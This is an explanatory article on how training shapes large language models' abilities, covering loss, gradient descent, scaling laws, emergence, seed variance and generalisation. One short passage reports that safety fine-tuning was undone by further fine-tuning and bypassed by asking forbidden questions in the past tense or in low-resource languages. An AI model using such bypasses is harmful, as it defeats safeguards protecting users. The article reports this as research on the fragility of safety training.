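# What remains poorly understood about how training gives large AI models their abilities

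## How a large model is trained, and what it would mean to understand the result

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Chatbots run on such models, as do the systems that now write software and attempt mathematical proofs. Developers write a procedure for training the model rather than the rules by which it answers. They run this procedure for weeks on an enormous body of text, and it produces a file of billions of numbers, called the model's *parameters* or *weights*. An *ability* is a kind of task that the model can do, such as translating from French or finding the fault in a program. Researchers establish which abilities a model has by testing it.

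Developers know every detail of the training procedure, but they cannot predict from it which abilities the finished model will have, and afterwards they often cannot explain why it has them. Researchers are trying to do both by studying *training dynamics*, the way a model's parameters and behaviour change during training.

### Predicting the next token

Neural networks work on numbers, so a tokeniser first splits the text into *tokens*, short strings that are often a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In nearly every large language model, the network that processes these tokens is a *transformer*, which is a stack of layers. The transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to mix information from earlier tokens into each list, and another operation to revise each list separately. These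 operations consist of multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions. The parameters are mostly the numbers to multiply by, and they are random at the start of training.

From the last layer the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the sentence opening "I like my coffee with cream and". Suppose the text goes on with "sugar". A model that gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5 did well and one that gave it 0.01 did badly. The *loss* measures how badly: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so 0.69 in the good case and 4.61 in the bad one. Over a batch of N tokens the loss is the average,

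L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies the right answer at every position.

Training lowers this number by *gradient descent*. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and the update rule moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

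θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. For example, a toy model with a single parameter θ might give "sugar" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ starts at 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss is the probability minus one, which is −0.5 at this point. With η = 1, the new θ is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.622 and lowers the loss to 0.474. A second step raises the probability to 0.706. Large runs use refinements of this rule that also take earlier gradients into account.

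Large models differ in scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their data, code and intermediate states. The larger model has 64 layers. In its main training stage, each update used 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million predictions. The model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage, which works out to about 656,000 updates. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates, then fell slowly to about a tenth of that.

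### After pretraining

This first and longest stage is *pretraining*. The Olmo team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. They ran this stage, which they call *midtraining*, twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two sets of parameters. They followed it with another 100 billion tokens that included long documents. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant, and *post-training* turns it into one.

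*Fine-tuning* usually starts with the same next-token loss applied to different text, which now consists of requests paired with good answers. For Olmo 3 Think, those answers contain long written-out reasoning. Preference tuning takes a better and a worse answer to the same request and adjusts the parameters so that the better one becomes more probable relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers instead of copying supplied text, a checker scores them (a program can compare a number with the known solution, or run a piece of code), and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, divides this work between a generator that produces answers and a trainer that computes updates from them, and generation takes most of the time and electricity. Because the model produces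 its own training data at this stage, each update changes the data used for later ones.

About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, and post-training took nine of them. Ettinger and colleagues ran the post-training stages several times with different settings. They say they had to find good settings by experiment because the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed.

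### Known equations, unforeseen results

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce training to four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss to minimise) and the learning rule with its random starting values. All four are explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. Physicists and biologists usually have to infer the governing equations from observation, but in deep learning the equations are written in the code.

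The obstacle, on their account, is complexity. In the toy model the slope depended on one number, but in a real network the slope for each parameter depends on the current values of the others. The 10,000th update therefore cannot begin until the 9,999 before it are done, and nobody has found a general shortcut. The data are also hard to summarize. Anyone can read any document in the Olmo corpus, but no compact description exists of what trillions of tokens of web text contain. The four ingredients and the *random seed* (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as starting parameters and data order) in principle determine the finished model, apart from small rounding differences. However, the only known way to work out the full result from them is to train the model.

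Even then, the output is a set of parameters, with no list of the model's abilities. The loss contains no term for arithmetic or translation. Olmo 3's base model closely follows that of its predecessor, OLMo 2, with largely identical settings; the big changes were in the data and in post-training. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scores 0.9 out of 100, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scores 78.1. The developers chose their data to improve reasoning, so a higher score was expected, but no equation in the recipe gives 78.1 or shows how much each change contributed to it.

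*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, notes that large models are hard to study both because of their size and because some of their behaviours do not occur in small ones, so researchers cannot follow the usual scientific practice of studying a simpler case first. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* quoted Lauro Langosco of Cambridge as saying that nobody would know GPT-5's abilities until OpenAI had trained and tested it. GPT-5 and several successors have since come out, and developers still find out what a new model can do by testing it. In the same article, the computer scientist Boaz Barak said that even in hindsight it is not straightforward to say why certain abilities appeared when they did.

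### Three questions about a trained model

Barak's remark and Langosco's address different questions, which people often conflate when they discuss whether anyone "understands" these models. One can ask what a finished model computes when it does a task, why training produced that computation when others might have fitted the data as well, and whether anybody could have predicted the outcome.

A small experiment that Trott describes shows the difference between the three. The word "lamb" means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb", and he and a co-author studied when models begin to distinguish such senses. They used the Pythia models, which come with many *checkpoints* (copies of the parameters saved during training). At each checkpoint, they compared the model's internal representations with human judgements of how related two uses of a word are. The models began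 to match the human judgements fairly abruptly around update 1,000, after about two billion tokens. At about the same time, two attention heads (the separate units that mix information between tokens) in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, began to draw strongly on the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". Disabling these heads reduced performance, but not to zero, and made no difference early in training.

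That is a good partial answer to what the model computes. The timing also bears on how the ability came about, since the heads and the behaviour changed together, but it leaves open what in the data or the update rule caused those particular heads to form. The researchers expected to find heads of this general kind but did not predict the update number or the location, which they found by looking. The location does not seem to be stable. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the same work as showing that the layer containing the most important heads varies between random seeds.

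Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. An engineer can correctly forecast a model's test score by fitting a curve to the scores of earlier models, without knowing how the model produces its answers. A complete description of one model's mechanism would not guarantee that the next model works the same way. Biderman and colleagues complain that most research in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, studies what a model computes and neglects why the computation developed.

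### Predicting, intervening, designing

The same paper, from June 2026, proposes judging whether understanding is growing by what people can do with it. It names three tests, in order of difficulty.

*Predicting* means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup before the run ends, and preferably before it starts. Developers can already predict the loss reasonably well using fitted formulas known as scaling laws, but they rarely try to predict most abilities and behaviours. *Intervening* means recognising during the run that a model is developing an undesirable property and redirecting it, for instance by changing the mix of data before a bias sets in.

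*Designing* means choosing the wanted properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. The paper illustrates failure with a modest goal, which is for an image generator to depict women in each profession at the rate US labour statistics report. Matching that rate in the training pictures does not work, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method produces the desired behaviour.

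They add that the tests are necessary signs of understanding, but that passing them would not amount to a theory. Someone could predict by extrapolating a curve, or design by searching through enough configurations, without explaining anything. Simon and colleagues set a different standard, a mathematical "mechanics" of learning derived from first principles.

Biderman and colleagues contrast this standard with what they see as the field's habit, which they name after the film-making phrase "fix it in post". When a model misbehaves, its developers ask what further fine-tuning would suppress the behaviour instead of asking why it arose. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for the word "CEO", the company quietly appended words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which changed the pictures but not the model's tendency. Safety fine-tuning of language models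 has proved similarly fragile. Other researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on harmless data, and have bypassed it by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

These cases show that repairs often leave the cause of a behaviour in place. But studying training might not have led to a better remedy, because nobody can yet explain what causes most of these behaviours. The paper concedes that developers under pressure to release need stopgaps. Its criticism applies to post-training used as repair, but post-training also builds abilities, as the Olmo scores suggest, and why it works for that purpose is just as unclear.

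### Open models and undisclosed ones

Studying how training produces behaviour requires the training data and a series of checkpoints, which only some developers release. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was built for such studies, and its offshoot PolyPythia repeats the training with different starting parameters. OLMo and Olmo 3 also come with their data and checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open too. Many better-known "open" models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, are released with only their final parameters, so outsiders can run and dissect them but cannot check their training data.

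Full release of a model lets outside researchers experiment on its training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from the published checkpoint and optimiser state of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, after 1,907,359 updates. The researchers ran the next stage of training themselves, using the published configuration, and gave a treated model and a control the same post-training settings. Nobody outside the companies that build leading commercial models can run this kind of experiment on them.

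The companies that build large models reveal little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 points of disclosure about their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69. On the properties of the training data (its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether there is enough detail to replicate it), the average was 15 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and methods. Only about half the companies disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each.

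The index's average had been 58 the year before, but the two years are hard to compare because the team kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged and made several stricter. The low level is harder to dispute, and newer evidence supports it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that developers disclose least about their strongest systems, and that a growing number withhold the training code, dataset size and number of parameters.

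Most of what researchers know about why training produces an ability comes from models with between 14 million and some tens of billions of parameters, while Gan and colleagues put the largest models at trillions. Results from small models may well hold for large ones, and several regularities do hold across the sizes that anyone has checked. But this inference is weakest for abilities that only large models have. The test scores of commercial models are also uncertain evidence, because none of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell how much of a high score reflects an ability and how much reflects questions that were in the training data.

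## Why a predictable loss does not tell us which abilities will appear

Developers get a scaling law for the loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to the size they want. The method works well enough that, according to Biderman and colleagues, laboratories use it to plan runs and to notice early when a run is going wrong. But the loss is an average over a very large body of text, and it is much harder to predict from that average how a model will do at particular tasks people care about, such as adding four-digit numbers or answering a law exam.

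### The scaling law for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, after "I like my coffee with cream and", some writers put "sugar" and others "honey". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from making a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.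 They come from fitting the curve to data, not from any theory of learning.

The study's test case compares two DeepMind models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both took about the same amount of *compute* (the number of arithmetic operations, roughly 6 × N × D). For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94. The same sum for Gopher gives 1.99, because its data term of 0.251 more than offsets its smaller parameter term. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for the smaller model trained on more text, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

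The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be only 0.06 lower than Gopher's. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to computer science, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The formula has no term for exam questions, so nobody could have worked out the MMLU score from it.

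The original constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original values were off because the paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely and because the program that searched for the best fit had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. One sign of the errors was a confidence interval so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify.

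| Model | Constants | Floor E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

For models of this size, the two versions predict losses that differ by less than 0.04. They differ much more in how far Chinchilla's loss is above the floor, which is 0.25 with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones. At Chinchilla's scale, the original parametric fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used and its two other estimation methods supported.

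Training on different text gives different constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, with the exponents of both terms required to be equal. It found a floor of about 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the practical advice still holds. When the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows, so a developer can choose the ratio without knowing the exponents exactly.

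Even the loss is predictable only to a degree. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that used less compute and tested it on runs that used more, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their smallest and largest runs led to different projections. The loss is still far more predictable than most of what people want to know about a model.

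### Emergence and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody can therefore predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family was a prominent example, with accuracy near zero in the smaller models and much higher in the largest. The claim worried AI safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear in a larger model without warning.

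A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published an influential reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the jump comes from how researchers score them. Suppose a task needs a 30-token answer and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of full credit is p^30.

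| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens out of 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who plots only the last column will report that the ability appeared suddenly. A small test makes the effect worse. At 0.80 per token, the model succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so a test of 100 questions will most likely record no successes. The model will then appear unable to do the task, even though it can do it very occasionally.

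The table is only an approximation because errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore checked the prediction on answers from four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to problems that involved multiplying two-digit numbers or adding four-digit numbers. For longer answers, accuracy rose abruptly with model size when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. When the researchers generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

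Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a simpler way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score that grows steadily with the logarithm of a model's scale, and a test that records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, although the underlying score grows no faster there.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had marked emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of the marked cases used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. This figure describes how the claimed abilities were measured, though people sometimes quote it as if 92% of emergence had been explained away. Showing that a jump disappears requires rescoring the same outputs with a smoother metric, and the researchers could do this only for GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, whose outputs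 they had access to. The count also doesn't establish that the remaining cases are genuine, although Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, read it that way.

The argument is strong for arithmetic, and it is a good reason to be careful with any all-or-nothing score. But it helps with forecasting less than it might seem to. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the steep curve that all-or-nothing scoring produces is often the one that matters to users. To predict that curve, a forecaster needs to know how the probability of getting each token right will grow on that particular task. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that this probability follows a smooth law, as the overall loss does, but for some tasks it apparently does not.

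### Jumps that remain under a smooth metric

The best evidence for this comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, gave it 12 tests, and plotted its scores against its loss instead of the model's size.

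The three models fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same scores if their losses were the same. On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

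Du and colleagues then tested whether the bend came from using accuracy as the metric. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can change gradually. The bend at a loss of 2.2 remained. They also tried the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used this score. In Du and colleagues' tests, the score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores if it always gives each of four options 25%. The early improvement was misleading because it came from models learning to spread their guesses evenly, without getting better at the questions.

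This result is limited because the team ran the check with smooth metrics only on the two exam sets. GSM8K gives credit only for an exactly correct final answer, so its late start could still be partly an effect of scoring. The scores also climb gradually once they start to rise, rather than jumping.

Thinking in terms of loss does clear up one confusion. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, helped by more training tokens and better-filtered data, which is awkward for anyone who says that the ability belongs to models above a certain size. If the threshold lies in the loss, the size at which a model crosses it depends on how much text the model has seen. To get a feel for the numbers, one can put a loss of 2.2 into the original Chinchilla formula. With 300 billion tokens, a model needs about 2.5 billion parameters to reach it; with 1.4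 trillion tokens, about 1.1 billion. (These sizes are only an illustration. The tokeniser and the mix of text both affect the loss, so a value from Du's models does not carry over to DeepMind's.)

However, Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 only by training models past it, so it could not be used to predict abilities in advance. They also say there may or may not be further thresholds at larger scales.

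Du and colleagues suspect that four quite different tests start to improve at the same point because they are the harder tests. Another possible explanation is *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and others, who conclude that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If many tests depend on in-context learning, they might well improve together. But Du's trivia and reading tests also came with worked examples, and the models improved on those tests from the beginning, so in-context learning can be at most part of the explanation.

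*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability, but lists others in which researchers saw sharp changes in smooth metrics, in the loss on individual examples, or in a model's internal representations during a single training run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, also concludes that smoother metrics remove only some of the jumps. The 2026 survey says it is still an open question whether a jump in behaviour corresponds to a change in how the model does the task.

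### From the loss to a test score

Between the overall loss and a score on a multiple-choice test there are several steps, and information disappears at some of them.

Most of the tokens that go into the average loss have nothing to do with any given ability. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 0.01 to 0.90, the loss on them falls by 4.5 but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula differ by nearly a hundred times that amount in their predictions for the same model. An error far too small to matter to someone planning a training run could therefore hide the appearance of a whole skill. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and others in which smooth total loss curves concealed sudden gains on particular kinds of text.

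Test questions also differ from training text. Du and colleagues point out that if the corpus contains nothing like a given question, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalises, and models with the same training loss may not generalise equally well. In their experiments, models with the same training loss mostly did generalise equally well, but this is not guaranteed for a different architecture or mix of data.

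The loss on the right answer determines that answer's probability, which is the exponential of minus the loss. But when the scorer compares the right answer with the wrong ones, the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong option 0.25, so it gets the point. A better-trained model gives the same two options 0.40 and 0.45, so it gets no point. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0.

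Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the most probable of four options, whose probabilities add up to 1. It will always be correct if the right option's probability is above 0.5 and always wrong if it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. The training loss is calculated only from the probability of the token that actually came next, so a scaling law for loss does not predict this division. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option.

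A model may also have the relevant knowledge and still fail to answer with one of the letters A to D. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. That cannot be the full explanation for Du's models, because they showed no delay on a reading-comprehension test that was also multiple-choice.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

An obvious way to forecast a larger model's score on a test is to predict its loss with a scaling law, then read the score off a curve of score against loss drawn from smaller models. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that this would work better for tests on which scores improve from the start. On the eight tests of this kind, the correlation between loss and score ran from −0.96 to −0.99, where −1 is a perfect straight line. On the four tests where improvement began later, it ran from −0.83 to −0.90.

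Du's team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. Their scores traced the curves clearly for eight of the tests but were all close to chance on the other four, which included MMLU. A forecaster who had only these small models would have predicted that MMLU scores would stay flat, and would have been wrong about the 32-billion-parameter model.

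Researchers have successfully predicted performance on some *benchmarks*, or standard tests. Biderman and colleagues mention work by Chen and others (2025) and Held and others (2026), along with the developers' own reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3. They also list a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho titled *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks*, where "downstream" refers to tests given after pretraining. The two findings are compatible. It is reasonable to try extrapolating on a benchmark where small models already improve steadily, but success there is not evidence that the method works for abilities that small models lack.

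Some researchers have tried to bring out early signs of an ability in small models. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Snell and others, who fine-tuned models on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale than usual. Perhaps the smaller models had enough capacity for the ability, but their pretraining data contained too few examples of it. If so, a series of fine-tuned models could help researchers estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning, before anyone trains a model that large. Researchers must know which ability to look for, so the method cannot help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

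### Runs that differ only in their random seed

All these forecasts are based on the assumption that a model's size, data and compute determine its score. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they have little chance of noticing if this assumption is false. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed.

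One of their tasks was to add 40-digit numbers after training on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits. With 200 seeds at each model size, the scores at many sizes fell into two clusters, with few in between. The higher cluster contained the models that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs (those with more than 20% accuracy) rose gradually, with one exception discussed below. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high once the successful runs became the larger group.

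A single run at each size is likely to show that jump as well. Suppose training succeeds 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time at four successive model sizes. Someone who trains one model per size has a 27% chance of seeing the first success at the second size, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. People who got these different results would report different thresholds for the same ability. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in a counting task, where one seed gave an abrupt rise with size and another gave a nearly straight line.

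The scores still split into two clusters when the team replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which varies smoothly. Harsh scoring therefore does not explain the clusters. This is a problem for the view that a smooth metric will always reveal smooth and predictable progress.

The results on the addition task are also a problem for the simplest version of emergence, in which an ability becomes learnable at the size where it appears. Successful runs began suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the models that varied in width. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. So there does seem to be a minimum capacity. But most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger, so someone who trained one model per size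 would probably have put the minimum too high.

In these experiments, "the threshold" could mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds, the size at which most runs do, or the size at which a developer can count on success. Averages over seeds can also mislead. In the counting task, larger models did worse on average over some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving with size.

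Zhao and colleagues tested whether real language models behave like this. Training many of them from scratch costs too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With more than 20%, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. At 10% they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. A Qwen model three times the size, trained on the same 10% mixture, reached at least about the level of guessing every time.

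Across the 80 seeds, the MMLU losses fell into separate groups, as the scores did, but the ordinary training losses were distributed smoothly around a single peak. Judged by training loss alone, the runs would have looked nearly interchangeable, even though only some could answer multiple-choice questions.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?"). The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. More capacity made the models more consistent but did not determine which rule they followed.

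This seems to conflict with Du's finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du's larger models may have been well past the point where every run succeeds, in which case the seed would make little difference. It is equally possible that three large runs were too few to reveal a split. The Qwen experiment can't settle this because restarting the last layers of a finished model is very different from repeating its pretraining. The addition and grammar experiments can't settle it either because their models were tiny.

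Training a large model dozens of times and comparing the results would show whether the clusters also occur at that scale, but no developer can afford to do this. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that it is usually feasible to train a large model only once. If the clusters do occur in large models, a forecaster could give only a probability that an ability near its threshold will appear, and nobody could check that probability with one run per model.

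## Why gradient descent finds solutions that generalise

In the experiment on turning statements into questions, two rules fitted the training examples equally well, and which one a model learned depended partly on its random seed. Almost all training data leave this kind of choice open, because countless functions fit any given set of examples and fail on everything else. Gradient descent only lowers the loss on the training examples, yet the networks it produces usually *generalise*, meaning that they are also correct on cases outside the training data. Researchers have several partial explanations for this and disagree about how much remains to be explained.

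### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested how much a network can memorise. The researchers trained networks to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Then they replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One picture of a cat might now be labelled "truck" and another "ship", so the networks could fit the labels only by memorising them.

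| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

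The networks memorised the list perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than with true labels. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network memorised 95.20% of about a million random labels.

This is a problem for classical statistical learning theory, which puts an upper limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones. The limit depends on *capacity*, roughly how flexibly a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the set can fit any labels, the theory gives no useful limit. Considering only the functions that gradient descent reaches, which may be a small part of what the network can represent, does not solve the problem. If those functions had low capacity, training on random labels would have failed, as Sterkenburg,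 Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

*Regularisation*, the use of deliberate restraints during training, explains only a little of the success. Inception scored 89.05% with two common techniques, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large parameters, and 85.75% with neither. The architecture matters much more. The fully connected network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits the true labels perfectly, but it scores 33 percentage points lower on new pictures. Inception detects the same local patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs.

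A network can learn something useful even by memorising random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training networks on random labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they were then trained on new images, and traced the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

### Double descent

In many experiments, as parameters are added to a model, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*. The standard account in statistics textbooks predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data.

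Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give an example that doesn't involve a neural network. They fit n noisy samples of a smooth curve with a weighted sum of p polynomials of increasing degree. When p is well below n, the sum isn't flexible enough to follow the noise. When p = n, only one set of weights generally fits every sample exactly, and the fitted curve has to swing wildly between samples. When p is above n, infinitely many sets of weights fit every sample exactly, so the error on new cases depends on which set training finds.

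A smaller example shows how gradient descent arrives at a particular solution. Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and a single training example that requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. The solutions include (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (2, 1), so if training starts from (0, 0), the parameters can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). They stop at (2, 1), the only solution on that line. This is also the solution with the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), although the loss has no term that favours a small norm. The tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called *implicit bias*.

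In the polynomial problem, the bias towards a small norm favours low degrees because the standard high-degree polynomials are smaller on average and so need larger weights to have the same effect. Gradient descent therefore fits most of the data with low-degree terms and uses the high-degree ones for the small corrections needed to reach the noisy points. The result depends on how the polynomials are scaled as well as on the update rule. When Lavie and colleagues rescaled them, the error in the many-parameter regime changed.

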